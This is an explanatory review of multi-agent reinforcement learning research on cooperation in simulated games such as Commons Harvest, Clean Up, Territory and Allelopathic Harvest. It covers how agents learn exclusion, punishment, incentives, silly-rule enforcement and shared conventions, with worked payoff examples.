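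Agapiou and colleagues note that, except near the end of an episode, a lone agent has no incentive to take the last apple in a patch, because it can always eat that apple later and the patch may recover in the meantime. The argument is weaker for an agent that discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, as theirs did. In the cross-shaped patch, leaving the last apple until the patch recovers is worth only about 0.84, while eating it at once is worth 1. The agent still has good reason to stop when two apples are left, because waiting is then worth about 3 and eating both is worth 2. It would also spare the last apple in a larger patch with twelve empty cells within range of that apple, because the first new apple would then appear after about 84 steps.

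An agent that leaves the last apple in a shared patch can't be sure the others will leave it too. Suppose seven agents share a patch, and each of the other six would independently leave the last apple with probability 0.9. The chance that all six leave it is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. Even if the patch survives, the agent can expect only a seventh of the apples that grow later, whereas eating the last one guarantees a reward of 1.

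One agent's restraint therefore protects very little, although one agent's work in Clean Up can benefit everyone. Guo and colleagues saw this difference in teams of different language models. One cooperative agent maintained the public good in OpenCleanup, which lowered its own return, but could not stop the others from exhausting the apples in the harvesting game.

### From plenty to collapse and back

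Perolat and colleagues first trained a single agent in a small orchard, where it learned to harvest sustainably along a near-optimal route. They then trained a group of independent learners on a large open map, designed so that one agent could not deplete it but several easily could. Agents could fire a beam that removed any agent it hit for 25 steps. A hit did not directly change the reward of the shooter or the target. The group went through three phases, which the paper calls naivety, tragedy and maturity.

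The naive phase lasted about 900 episodes. The agents first wandered at random and ate any apples they found, and the orchard stayed full. They gradually learned to head for the densest patches and learned not to fire the beam, since it brought them no benefit they could detect.

In the tragedy phase, the agents, each learning from its own reward, had become so good at collecting apples that the orchard had no time to recover. By about step 500 of an episode, no apples were left and none could grow. At the lowest point, the agents collected fewer than half as many apples per episode as when they moved at random.

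Returns began to recover after about 1,500 episodes. When apples were very scarce, agents discovered that they could remove a rival by firing at it and take the apples it would have eaten. Later they fired when apples were less scarce, and eventually when there were plenty. The harvest grew as the firing increased and ended slightly above its original level, and the apples now lasted the whole episode.

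The orchard recovered because fewer agents were picking apples. If beam hits keep four of twelve agents out of play at any moment, only eight are harvesting, and the apples can last even if those eight take everything within reach. If agents had instead learned to leave apples for later, those trained without the beam would not have exhausted the orchard so often.

Wu and Silva also attribute the recovery to exclusion. In their harvesting game, the earnings of learners without reputation peaked at about 67 each, then fell to about 50. They report no later recovery, although these agents also had a beam, so learners do not always recover through exclusion.

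Their reputation system produced something closer to restraint. An agent's reputation falls if another agent sees it eat one of the last two apples in view, and rises if another sees it stand beside such an apple without eating it. It also falls if the agent fires at a player in good standing. When reputation counted towards their reward, agents kept collecting apples until later in the episode. They also spent less time out of play, so having fewer active harvesters can't explain the result. But the designers added the reward for sparing the last apples, so the result does not show that agents would learn restraint if they were rewarded only for eating apples.

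### Walls, owners and inequality

Some agents in the 2017 experiments learned to harvest sparingly, but only in an area they could defend. When only one of the twelve agents had the beam, it stayed in a smaller part of the map than the others, usually kept a healthy stock of apples there and earned more than they did. The other eleven generally exhausted the rest of the map. Like the lone learner in the small orchard, the armed agent could leave apples unpicked because they were likely to be there when it came back.

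Perolat and colleagues then gave every agent the beam and built four maps to vary how easily agents could keep others out. The first three maps had the same arrangement of apples but different walls. Each region had one entrance on the first map and three on the second, while the third map had no interior walls. The fourth map also had single entrances, but in one region the apples were closer together and so grew back faster.

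Rewards were more unequal on the maps with single entrances. The first agent that learned to guard a region could keep most of the reward for a long time. Others eventually caught up on the map with equal regions, but never did on the map with one fertile region. The first agent to learn had no such advantage on the maps with more entrances or no interior walls. Since three of the maps differed only in their walls, this is good evidence that easier exclusion caused the inequality.

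Melting Pot has three Commons Harvest maps, which differ in how easily agents can defend the apples. On the open map, self-interested agents strip the patches. On the closed map, each room of apples has one entrance. Leibo and colleagues describe agents there first learning to zap invaders in the corridor and then, once their future harvest is secure, learning to pick sustainably. On the third map, rooms have two entrances, which a pair of agents must guard together.

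Excluding others is also part of the intended solution in the test scenarios. In both open-map scenarios, five focal agents play with two bots that overharvest, and Agapiou and colleagues expect the focal agents to zap the bots when they come too close to a patch. In one closed-map scenario, two focal agents start inside the rooms, surrounded by bots that never fire but would strip the apples if they got in. A good score there requires skill in guarding and managing a patch, but not a willingness to leave apples for others.

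Agapiou and colleagues acknowledge that agents could take turns harvesting instead, which might produce as many apples with less inequality. They have never seen agents learn to do this, and the lower inequality would not raise the group's score, which is an average. Seven agents who eat 10 apples each have the same average as a group in which one agent eats 70 and the other six eat none.

### People in a similar orchard

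The growth rule in these games comes from an experiment with people that Marco Janssen and colleagues published in 2010. Participants in this line of research moved figures around a screen in real time and earned money in proportion to what they collected. In the 2010 experiment they could also pay a fee to fine another player. Perolat and colleagues point out that a fine changes only the score, while their beam has an effect within the game. A fined player can keep harvesting at once, so fines, unlike the beam, could relieve the resource only by persuading people to harvest differently.

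A 2008 experiment by Janssen and Elinor Ostrom is a closer parallel. According to Perolat and colleagues, its participants often cooperated by dividing the resource into separate territories. Territories have also developed in real fisheries, including the lobster industry in Maine. The parallel is limited because people arrived at their territories as a way of cooperating, whereas the agents held theirs by shooting intruders.

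Perolat and colleagues also note that their agents could not bargain, try to build consensus, think about one another's thoughts or appeal to local officials, as people who share a resource do. They suggest that trial and error may sometimes be enough without these abilities. The experiments support this where agents can exclude one another, but they give no reason to expect that the same agents could agree to share an open field.

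### Claiming walls in Territory

In Territory, agents earn reward from walls instead of apples. An agent claims a wall by touching it with a brush or by flinging paint up to two cells ahead. The paint takes 25 steps to dry, and the wall gives no reward until then. A dry wall gives its owner an average reward of 0.01 per step, so 100 steps give as much reward as one apple in Commons Harvest.

Any fresh paint restarts the 25-step drying time. If two neighbours keep painting over each other's colour before it dries, neither earns anything from that wall, so both would gain from a settled border. An agent can also throw paint across a wall two cells thick and colour its neighbour's side. Agapiou and colleagues consider this somewhat aggressive, though less so than firing the beam.

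Two hits from the beam permanently destroy a wall, so players can walk through the gap and nobody can claim that wall again. Two hits also remove a player for the rest of the episode, and all of that player's walls become unclaimed. This makes an attack more tempting than in Commons Harvest, where a removed rival comes back. The victim also cannot retaliate, so direct reciprocity gives an agent little protection against a neighbour that shoots first.

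### How one invasion can spread

On the Rooms map, each of nine agents starts in its own room. The layout suggests that each agent should paint its own room and stay there, a division the agents can reach without communicating. Borders are harder to settle on the Inside Out map, where five agents enter a new random maze every episode and have to divide the territory as they meet.

An invented example shows what an agent in Rooms might gain by attacking another. Suppose every room has 30 walls, so a settled owner earns 0.30 per step. Agent A destroys two of B's walls, removes B and claims the other 28. Once the paint is dry, A earns 0.58 per step, nearly double its earlier income, and B earns nothing. Their combined income falls only slightly, from 0.60 to 0.58.

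A could also lose the fight, and with it all income from its own room. With rewards discounted at 0.99 per step, A's own 30 walls are worth 30 to it. The 28 new ones are worth about 22, since they earn nothing while the paint dries. Ignoring the time spent fighting and painting, A gains from attacking only if it wins more than about 58 per cent of such fights. A should therefore stay in its own room if its neighbour is evenly matched and defends itself.

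Once A has left its room, its walls are undefended, so its neighbour C can take them with little risk. C then leaves its own room open to D. Agapiou and colleagues warn that a single greedy agent can set off a wider conflict this way, and every break-in destroys walls that nobody can replace. The peaceful division is easy to learn, but each agent's reason to keep to it depends on its neighbours staying home too.

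### Aggressors and idle neighbours

Agapiou and colleagues built four scenarios for Rooms, with two kinds of bot.

| Scenario | Focal agents | Bots | What the scenario tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 aggressor | Whether a peaceful group can defend itself against one invader |
| 1 | 1 | 8 aggressors | Whether an agent can defend itself on every side |
| 2 | 8 | 1 that does nothing | Whether a group stays at peace when one room is there for the taking |
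| 3 | 1 | 8 that do nothing | Whether an agent notices that it can safely expand |

The aggressors learned from the game's ordinary reward, with nothing extra for zapping, but they trained alongside agents that did earn extra for it and came to invade their neighbours frequently. A self-interested learner's respect for borders may therefore depend heavily on the neighbours it had in training. Agents that trained only with peaceful neighbours may never have learned to defend a room, and this weakness would go unnoticed until an aggressor arrived.

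Scenario 2 tests resistance to temptation, one of the behaviours the contest's designers expected from this game. The idle bot leaves its walls unpainted and does not defend itself, so any neighbour can remove it and take the room. But an agent with two rooms may be unable to guard both, which could tempt its other neighbours to invade.

An agent that leaves the empty room alone might be restraining itself, or it might not have noticed that the room was free. Agapiou and colleagues recommend comparing the result with scenario 3, where everyone else is idle and expansion carries no risk. The table gives the expected behaviour of three kinds of agent, inferred from the rules of the game rather than measured.

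| Kind of agent | One idle neighbour (scenario 2) | Eight idle neighbours (scenario 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Never leaves its room | Stays at home | Stays at home and earns no more than usual |
| Takes any undefended walls | Invades, and may start a wider conflict | Takes most of the map |
| Expands only when no rival can exploit its absence | Stays at home | Takes most of the map |

Only the last kind of agent is resisting temptation, and its motive is caution more than respect for a neighbour's property.

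The score in scenario 2 does not reliably show which kind of agent is playing. If all eight focal agents stay at home, they hold one room each. The score is highest when one of them gives in to the temptation to take the ninth room and the others do not react. The average then rises to 9/8, or 1.125 rooms, minus any walls lost in the break-in. To measure restraint, an observer should record who breaks through a wall, who fires first and whether other agents then leave their rooms.

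### Recent results are few

Little work from 2025 or 2026 reports how trained agents behave in Territory. The closest example, *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), reanalysed the entries to the 2023 contest, in which Rooms was one of four games. It used each entry's scores in 51 scenarios across the four games to estimate how likely the entry was to have each of seven cooperative abilities. These included reciprocity, forgiveness and convention following, but not resistance to temptation. Entries with higher overall scores tended to do especially well in scenarios that required none of the seven abilities, and the winning team had written its policy for each game by hand. The analysis did not model differences between the games, so an entry's profile cannot be used to tell whether its agents stayed in their own rooms.

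## When do agents learn to punish or reward one another?

Agents that learn only from their own rewards seldom keep punishing others, because punishing lowers the punisher's own reward while everyone shares the benefit. Agents have punished reliably when researchers gave them extra reward for doing so or built punishment into their design. They have learned to reward one another when their learning rule accounted for how a reward changes the recipient's behaviour.

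### Telling a sanction from an attack

An agent that fires a zapping beam may be punishing the target, defending itself or removing a rival. It is sanctioning only if its decision to fire depends on what the target has done. Leibo and colleagues point out that competition over apples is the only possible motive for firing in Gathering, so even frequent hits are not sanctions.

An agent in Clean Up may hit free riders more often than cleaners only because it fires more in the orchard, where free riders spend most of their time. Cleaners spend most of theirs at the river. Suppose an agent hits others in 30 per cent of its orchard encounters and never at the river, whether or not they clean. If 90 of its 100 encounters with free riders and 20 of its 100 encounters with cleaners took place in the orchard, it would hit free riders 27 times and cleaners 6 times. To identify punishment, an observer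 has to compare how often the agent hits free riders and cleaners in the same place, with about as many apples nearby.

Self-defence is harder to separate from punishment because both are responses to what the other player does. The clearest evidence of punishment comes from third-party punishment, in which an agent hits a player that has wronged someone else and is no threat to the agent itself.

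Games differ in what the beam does and in what the shooter gains from it, apart from any change in the target's behaviour. The table's fines for Clean Up and the apple-harvesting game come from the versions Wei and colleagues used, and its rules for Allelopathic Harvest come from Agapiou and colleagues.

| Game | What happens to the target | Cost to the shooter | What else the shooter gains |
|---|---|---|---|
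| Clean Up (Melting Pot) | Leaves the game for 50 steps | Time | Fewer rivals for the apples |
| Clean Up and Harvest with fines | Loses 50 reward | 1 reward | Nothing directly |
| Allelopathic Harvest | First hit: freezes for 25 steps and carries a mark. Second hit within 50 steps: leaves for 25 steps and loses 10 reward | Time, including a 4-step wait between shots | Berries the target would have eaten |
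| Territory | After two hits, leaves for the rest of the episode | Time | Walls that no longer have an owner |

A fine is the easiest of these to interpret, because the target stays in the game and keeps competing for apples. But an agent could still use fines to keep rivals out of its part of the orchard, much as agents in Commons Harvest use the beam to guard a patch.

The mark in Allelopathic Harvest lets one agent finish a punishment that another began. It also shows bystanders which agents have been punished, and *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021) uses a similar mark to let agents learn a norm by watching.

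In *Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix*, a player can sanction another only by defecting when they next meet or by avoiding it. In *Coins*, players can sanction only through the coins they take. Some of Agapiou and colleagues' *Coins* bots do this even though it lowers their own reward. If the partner takes three of the bot's coins within 150 steps, the bot prioritises the partner's coins for 75 steps, then takes coins of any colour for another 75 steps before cooperating again.

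### Who pays for punishment?

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, work out how large a fine has to be in a simple public goods game without a map. Each of five players has 1 unit and can put it into a pool, which the game triples and divides equally. A contributor gets back 3/5 of its own unit, so contributing costs it 0.4. If each of the other four players fines a non-contributor δ, contributing is the better choice when

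4δ > 0.4,

that is, when δ is above 0.1. If only one of the four bothers to punish, its fine has to be above 0.4.

Each player would rather leave the fining to the others. Suppose imposing a fine lowers the punisher's payoff by 0.7 and persuades the target to contribute in one more round. That contribution gives every player 0.6, so the punisher ends up 0.1 worse off and the three bystanders each gain 0.6. The punisher would come out ahead if the target contributed for a second round as well, but it would do better still if a bystander had imposed the fine. Benefiting from the cooperation that punishment brings about while leaving the punishing to others is called second-order free riding.

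Punishment is also hard for agents to learn because its benefit is delayed. The punisher loses reward immediately, but a target that is still learning changes its policy only after an update, and the change may take many episodes to show. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action only with rewards from the same episode, so the punisher learns from the loss but not from the later benefit. This probably helps to explain why McKee and colleagues' selfish agents soon stopped fining one another in Clean Up.

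If an authority imposes the penalties, no player has to give up payoff to punish another. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents deliberated about rules for their own societies in three environments, with ten runs in each. None of the 30 runs produced a rule telling agents to give up some of their own payoff to reduce another's. The agents did propose penalties, but always for the simulation or an overseer to apply.

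### The silly-rules experiment

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) gives agents a direct reason to punish and studies how they learn to do it. Eight agents at a time, drawn from a population of twelve, collect berries of 24 colours for 1,000 steps. Each berry is worth 4 points. One colour is poisonous, and 100 steps after eating it an agent starts to get only 1 point per berry. Berries are plentiful, so agents don't need to remove rivals, which makes their use of the beam easier to interpret than in Clean Up.

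An agent has difficulty tracing the poison to its source because it eats many other berries before the poison takes effect. A taboo gives it a faster signal. When an agent eats a taboo berry, the others see it change colour, though it cannot see its own mark. If another agent then hits it with the beam, the marked agent loses 35 points and the mark disappears. The shooter loses 20 points for firing and receives 35, a net gain of 15. If the target is unmarked, the shooter loses 20 points and the target loses 35. An agent that cannot yet tell marked players from unmarked ones therefore gains from firing only if more than 57 per cent of its hits land on marked players.

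Köster and colleagues compared three conditions:

- **No rules:** no berry is taboo, and punishing never pays.
- **Important rule:** the poisonous berry is taboo.
- **Silly rule:** the poisonous berry is taboo, and so is one harmless berry.

Agents learned to avoid the poison under either set of rules, but not without rules. After the early stages of training, groups with rules also earned more than groups without them, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment. In the middle of training, groups with the silly rule earned the most. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods, and these groups' advantage over groups with only the important rule was statistically significant only in the fourth and fifth, after correction for multiple comparisons. Late in training, groups with two taboo berries ate fewer taboo berries in total than groups with one.

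The order in which agents learn explains this. They first stopped hitting unmarked players, which brought only losses, and then got better at hitting marked ones. They learned to leave taboo berries alone last, because until punishment is reliable, a taboo berry is worth the same 4 points as any other.

Agents have to learn to avoid each colour of taboo berry separately, but they need the same skills to hit a marked player whichever berry that player ate. They have to notice the mark, give chase and aim. A second taboo puts more marked players on the map early in training, so agents get more practice at hitting them. The group then punishes poison-eaters sooner and more reliably, and its members learn to avoid the poison faster.

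To test this account, Köster and colleagues took agents from different points in training and put each one alone in an empty room with a single berry or a marked player. Agents trained with the silly rule went after the marked player more readily and avoided the poisonous berry more. Among populations with only the important rule, those whose agents punished more in this test early in training ate less poison in it later (a correlation of −0.86). With the silly rule, the correlation was weaker (−0.46) and could have been due to chance. The comparison between conditions is good evidence that the silly rule caused the faster learning, but the evidence that it worked through practice is less direct.

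*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) had already proposed a different benefit of silly rules. In its model, these rules give agents more chances to see whether a group enforces its rules, which helps them decide whether to stay. The empty-room test supports practice as the explanation for the berry game, because an agent alone with one marked player has no group to observe. Both effects could still operate in a larger society.

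### Objections to the silly-rules result

The designers decided which berries were taboo, made the game mark players who broke the taboo, and rewarded agents for hitting marked players. The agents learned to recognise, catch and hit marked players, and to avoid the berries that led to punishment.

The reward for correct punishment removes second-order free riding from the game. An agent that punishes correctly earns almost as much as it would from four berries, and because the first hit clears the mark, agents have a reason to punish before others do. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they supplied this reward and did not show how it could arise. They suggest that groups might also punish members who fail to punish, and they expect that agents would learn to do so if the game marked such members too, but they did not test this.

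The experiment also does not show that the extra rule has to be pointless. A second useful rule, such as a taboo on another poisonous berry, might give agents the same practice without punishing anyone for a harmless act. Each correct punishment lowers the group's total by 20 points, since the other 35 points only pass from one agent to another. A poisoned agent that then eats 50 berries loses 150 points, so preventing one such case makes up for seven correct punishments. Once agents have learned to avoid the poison, however, the silly rule has little further benefit.

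An earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), varied the number of players, the number of berry colours and the delay before the poison took effect. The silly rule tended to help more in larger groups and when the poison was harder to identify, but the pattern was uneven, and the benefit was largest in groups of the standard eight players. The silly rule also had a longer-lasting advantage. Some populations with only one taboo learned to stop hitting unmarked players, a mistake that loses the group 55 points each time, but later relapsed, while populations with two taboos did not.

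Köster and colleagues do not conclude that this is why human societies have arbitrary taboos. An evolutionary explanation would also have to show that people who refuse to help enforce such rules end up no better off than those who do.

### Learning to pay others

A sanction can also be a benefit. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, gave each agent a second neural network, an incentive function, alongside its policy. The network receives what the agent sees and what the other agents have just done, and it sets a reward of zero or more for each of them. Training repeats four steps:

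1. The agents play an episode, and each receives the game's reward plus whatever the others give it.
2. Each agent updates its policy from that total.
3. The agents play another episode with their new policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function to increase its own game reward in the second episode, less a charge for the rewards it gave in the first.

If ηᵢ stands for the adjustable numbers in agent i's incentive function, θⱼ for agent j's updated policy and Vᵢ for agent i's return from the game, then the direction of the adjustment, before the charge, is

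Σⱼ (∂θⱼ/∂ηᵢ) × (∂Vᵢ/∂θⱼ).

The first factor is how much a change in the reward alters what the recipient learns, and the second is how much that alteration helps the giver. A LOLA agent also accounts for how its partner will learn, but it influences the partner only through its own behaviour in the game and has to predict the partner's update. Yang and colleagues' agents give rewards to the partner directly and wait until it has learned from them.

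A game called Escape Room illustrates why agents need a way to reward one another. In the two-player version, one agent has to pull a lever, losing 1 point, before the other can leave through a door and collect 10. Neither has a reason to pull the lever for the other. If one agent offers 2 points for pulling it, the agent that pulls it gains 1 overall and the agent that leaves keeps 8.

Over 20 training runs, agents with the incentive function came close to the best possible total of 9, while ordinary learners ended with a negative total. Learners that could choose a "give reward" action sometimes solved the game, but their results varied widely between runs. Ordinary learners have the same trouble with the timing of gifts as with the timing of fines.

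In a small two-player Clean Up, one agent learned to clean while the other ate almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Their combined harvest approached that of agents trained centrally on a shared reward, and exceeded that of inequity-averse agents. Yang and colleagues tested what the eater was rewarding by pairing it with three scripted partners. One cleaned the river, one fired the cleaning beam but missed the waste, and one moved about in the river without cleaning. At several points in training, the eater gave clearly more reward for successful cleaning than for a miss, so its rewards were sanctions that responded to what the partner did. Late in training it began to reward misses as well, probably because its real partner no longer missed, so it no longer experienced the difference.

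The designers built in the look-ahead and the channel for giving rewards, and the agents learned whom to reward and for what. Recipients cannot refuse a reward, and givers can use rewards to exploit them. When Yang and colleagues paired one of their agents with an ordinary learner in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, their agent rewarded the learner for cooperating and then defected against it. They also warn that the penalty for giving rewards can push the rewards to zero before the agent can measure their effect.

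In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2021) found that agents with learned incentives kept swinging between cooperation and defection during training. They attribute this mainly to second-order free riding, in which each agent benefits from leaving others to reward good behaviour. Cooperation became stable in both a public goods game and a commons game when they used a learning method that encouraged incentives based on homophily, the human tendency to associate with similar people.

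### Gifts

Gifting, which Lupu and Precup introduced in 2020, is a simpler scheme that adds a "give reward" action to the game and leaves the learning rule unchanged. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) describes two forms. In the zero-sum form, the giver loses exactly what the recipient gains. In the budget form, each agent can give away a fixed amount per episode without reducing its own reward.

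A zero-sum gift has the advantage over a fine that it leaves the group's total reward unchanged, but a self-interested learner loses reward immediately when it gives, so it has a reason to stop. Giving agents a separate budget for gifts removes that reason, but doesn't give them a reason to favour cooperators. The budget also adds reward that nobody earned in the game, so the number of apples or coins collected is a better measure of whether the group is better off. According to Yang and colleagues' summary of earlier evidence, gifts can improve cooperation during some phases of training.

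These gifts are numbers added to a reward. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) notes that this leaves out a common kind of giving, in which one agent hands over an object that another needs for its task.

### When punishment lowers the group's return

Punishment reduces the group's reward before it can increase it. In the versions of Clean Up with fines, a single hit takes 51 points from the group. If a spell of cleaning earns the group a net 14 apples, as in the invented example of five agents at the river, the fine must lead to four extra spells before the group breaks even. In Melting Pot's version, the beam removes a player for 50 steps, during which that player might have cleaned.

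The power to punish can also hinder collective work. *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (2020) studied a berry-planting game in which a more uniform field grows back faster. Agents concentrated on one kind of berry more thoroughly when the experimenters disabled the zapping beam. In Perolat and colleagues' commons, the beam helped by removing agents from an overcrowded orchard, but in the planting game it removes workers needed for replanting.

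One population can cooperate more than another and still earn less reward. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) compared punishment by the victim (direct punishment) with punishment by a third party in a repeated prisoner's dilemma without a map. Populations with third-party punishment ended up cooperating more, but those with direct punishment earned the highest total reward.

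Rewarding agents for punishing others can lead to much worse outcomes. Tang and colleagues tested two earlier methods that give agents an artificial reward for punishing. In Coins, one method led both agents to punish every action, and neither learned to collect coins. The other method did worse than ordinary independent learning in three other grid games. Köster and colleagues also rewarded punishment, but their agents lost 20 points whenever they hit an unmarked player, which discouraged indiscriminate firing.

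Tang and colleagues' own method punishes only what it identifies as defection, and punishes less often if that has no effect. Each agent first trains a network to predict which action by another player would most reduce the agent's own reward. It treats an action as a defection if the network gives it a higher probability than an even spread over all actions would, and it punishes more severely the higher that probability is. After the first two stretches of play, the chance of punishing a defection is

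p = 1 − (share of past stretches in which punishment failed to reduce defection).

If punishment failed in three of four stretches, the agent punishes only a quarter of the defections it detects from then on.

Groups using this method collected more reward than groups using any of the alternatives in Coins and in three other small games, which involved clearing snow, hunting stags and foraging. Under most of the other methods, agents had an ordinary "punish" action but did not use it well. Replacing the detector with an untrained network cut the reward in Coins from 24.6 to almost nothing, and in the foraging game from 439 to 61. Fixing p at 1 made almost no difference when all agents used the method, because they soon stopped defecting. It did matter with partners that defected regardless, because an agent with p fixed at 1 kept giving up reward to punish them.

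These totals count only the game's own rewards and leave out both fines and the reward agents give up to impose them. The omission probably matters little at the end of training, when punishment was rare, but it hides how much reward the group lost to punishment earlier. A formula also determines whether agents punish, so they never decide whether punishing is worth the lost reward and cannot leave it to others. The method therefore avoids second-order free riding by design. The agents learn instead to recognise defection and to avoid being punished themselves.

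The detector would probably work poorly in Clean Up, which Tang and colleagues did not test. It looks for actions that reduce the agent's reward on the same step, whereas neglecting the river does its damage many steps later. A punisher there would need to know what a free rider has failed to do and when to stop punishing. For example, the turn-taking bots in one Clean Up scenario eat for the first 200 steps and start cleaning on schedule whether or not anyone punishes them. Agapiou and colleagues warn that some groups may become so intent on punishing these bots that they score badly.

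## How do groups settle on a convention, and do newcomers follow it?

Groups of learning agents have settled on shared conventions, even when some members preferred a different one. Adoption spreads gradually over many episodes and often stops before it reaches everyone. There is less evidence that an agent entering an unfamiliar group will notice its convention and follow it. Punishment can help maintain a convention, but *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) explains that coordination alone can sustain one, while a social norm usually has the threat of sanctions behind it.

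### How the berry field works

The main test is *Allelopathic Harvest*. In Agapiou and colleagues' version, each episode starts with 348 unripe berry plants, 116 each of red, green and blue. Agents can replant only unripe plants and eat only ripe berries. A berry is worth 2 to an agent that prefers its colour and 1 to any other agent. Of the sixteen agents, eight prefer red, eight prefer green and none prefer blue.

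At each step, an unripe plant ripens with a probability of 0.000005 times the number of plants of its colour. If the field has r red, g green and b blue plants, all unripe, the expected number of berries that ripen in a step is

0.000005 × (r² + g² + b²).

An even split gives 0.000005 × 3 × 116², or about 0.20 berries per step. A single colour gives 0.000005 × 348², or about 0.61, three times as many.

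The table shows what each agent could earn in a 2,000-step episode if the agents shared the berries of every colour equally, ate them as soon as they ripened and spent no time planting.

| Field | Berries per agent | Reward if it prefers red | Reward if it prefers green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 25 | 34 | 34 |
| All red | 76 | 151 | 76 |
| All green | 76 | 76 | 151 |
| All blue | 76 | 76 | 76 |

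An agent that prefers red therefore more than doubles its reward if the whole field turns green. If agents in the mixed field left one another's favourite berries alone, each would earn 42, still well below 76. The gain would disappear only if agents that liked the winning colour took so many berries that the others got less than about 44 per cent of an equal share.

Whether players want different fields depends on the version of the game. In the rules Leibo and colleagues published for the first Melting Pot release, every player gets a reward of 2 for red, so they should all want the same field.

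### Agreeing on a colour and doing the planting

Two problems make it hard for agents to settle on a single colour, even when all of them would gain from it. The start-up problem is that planting achieves little until enough agents plant the same colour. The free-rider problem comes later, when each agent would rather eat and leave the remaining planting to others.

The ripening formula shows why both arise. If an agent changes one plant from a colour with n plants to a colour with m plants, the field produces an extra

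0.00001 × (m − n + 1)

berries per step. In an evenly split field, this comes to 0.02 of a berry over the whole episode, for all sixteen agents together. An agent planting alone is wasting its time.

Now suppose that 300 plants are red, 24 are green and 24 are blue. Turning a green plant red adds about 2.8 berries over the next 1,000 steps, but the planter's equal share is only 0.17 of a berry. With rewards discounted at 0.99 per step, that share is worth less than 0.02 of a berry. The average agent in this field eats about 0.03 of a berry per step, so an agent that spends even one step planting may lose more than it gains.

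A third difficulty is telling stubbornness from bargaining when agents disagree over the colour. A stubborn agent keeps planting its favourite colour after another has taken a clear lead, while agents that bargain adjust their planting to one another. To check for bargaining, an experimenter could hold one group's planting fixed and see whether the other group still changes its own.

Stubborn agents can sometimes overturn a convention. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested this in a naming game without a map, in which language-model agents try to choose the same name as their partner. In one run, all 24 agents shared a convention until six became committed to a different name and never switched. After 162 interactions, the whole group used the new name. Two models changed convention when 20 per cent of agents were committed,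 five needed 30 per cent or more, and two kept the old convention at every share tested.

### Conventions formed by habit

In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, Köster, McKee and colleagues tested whether model-free learning, in which agents learn from past rewards without planning ahead, is enough to produce a convention. They trained self-interested agents in a larger berry field, with 24 players, five colours and 685 plants.

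One measure of a convention is how far the planted field departs from what the agents' own preferences would produce. If 11 of 24 agents prefer red and every agent plants only its favourite colour, about 46 per cent of the field should be red. A much higher share suggests that other agents are planting red too. But the share would also rise if the agents that prefer red planted more than the rest, so an observer also needs to check what each group plants.

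The experiment varied the starting field and the agents' tastes separately:

| Field at the start | Tastes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One colour | All prefer that colour | Most berries eaten |
| One colour | Four equal groups, each with its own favourite | As many berries, with no planting or zapping |
| Five colours | All prefer the same colour | Fewer berries |
| Five colours | Four equal groups, each with its own favourite | Fewest berries, with little progress towards any colour |

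Agents with different tastes could thus keep an existing convention, but they had much more trouble creating one. Even agents that all preferred the same colour stopped planting once it covered about 58 per cent of the field. Since they had nothing to disagree about, this is good evidence that free riding held them back. Splitting the agents into four groups with different tastes reduced the harvest further. Only the tastes had changed, so disagreement caused this further loss.

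The clearest sign of a convention came from longer training with groups of 11, 5, 4 and 4 agents, in which the largest group preferred red. Each group first planted its favourite colour, but the agents that preferred blue then switched to red, and those that preferred yellow switched later. This looks like one side giving way in a bargain, although nobody held the red group's planting fixed to test whether the others were responding to it.

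Strength of preference, as well as group size, influenced which colour won. A group of 8 with a very strong preference could shift the field away from the favourite of a group of 16. Groups did better when all members valued their favourite equally than when members differed widely around the same average. Köster, McKee and colleagues had instead expected a few enthusiasts to help their group take the lead.

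When four groups were the same size, agents settled on the brightest berries, even though brightness had no effect on reward. No one could have predicted that from payoffs alone. Chance can matter too, as in Hughes and colleagues' explanation of why agents take turns at the river.

In another test, the experimenters trained 12 neural networks and drew 24 players from them at random for each episode, allowing repeats. The most common taste therefore varied between episodes, and agents could have gained by changing which colour they backed, but they never learned to. They had learned what to plant on average, but not how to find out what the current group was planting, which a newcomer needs to do.

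### Learning what the group punishes

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues designed an agent that learns its group's rules from punishment. In their study, an act counts as an offence if the group tends to zap agents that have done it, whereas in the silly-rules experiment the designers decided which berries were taboo.

Whenever one agent has another within range of its zapping beam, the game records what the first agent saw and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval and holding fire as approval. Every agent receives the records of the whole group, and training proceeds as follows:

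1. Each agent trains its own classifier, a neural network that looks at the recorded image and estimates the probability q that the agent in that position fired.
2. The classifier learns by reducing the average of −z log q − (1 − z) log(1 − q), where z is 1 if the agent fired and 0 if it did not.
3. When an agent zaps another, it gains an extra 0.2 if its classifier gave a probability of at least 0.5, and loses 0.4 otherwise. Holding fire earns nothing.
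4. The agent's policy receives the classifier's verdict and learns from the game's reward plus this extra term.
5. After a set number of steps, the designers stop the classifier from learning, while the policy continues to learn.

Suppose the classifier gives a 90 per cent probability of firing. Its error is 0.11 if the agent did fire and 2.30 if it did not, so confident mistakes have the largest effect on learning. The extra reward discourages random zapping, because an agent loses reward unless more than two thirds of its hits match the classifier's verdict.

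Agents have a built-in motive to punish in line with the group, but they get no bonus for obeying its rules. They learn to obey in order to avoid being zapped.

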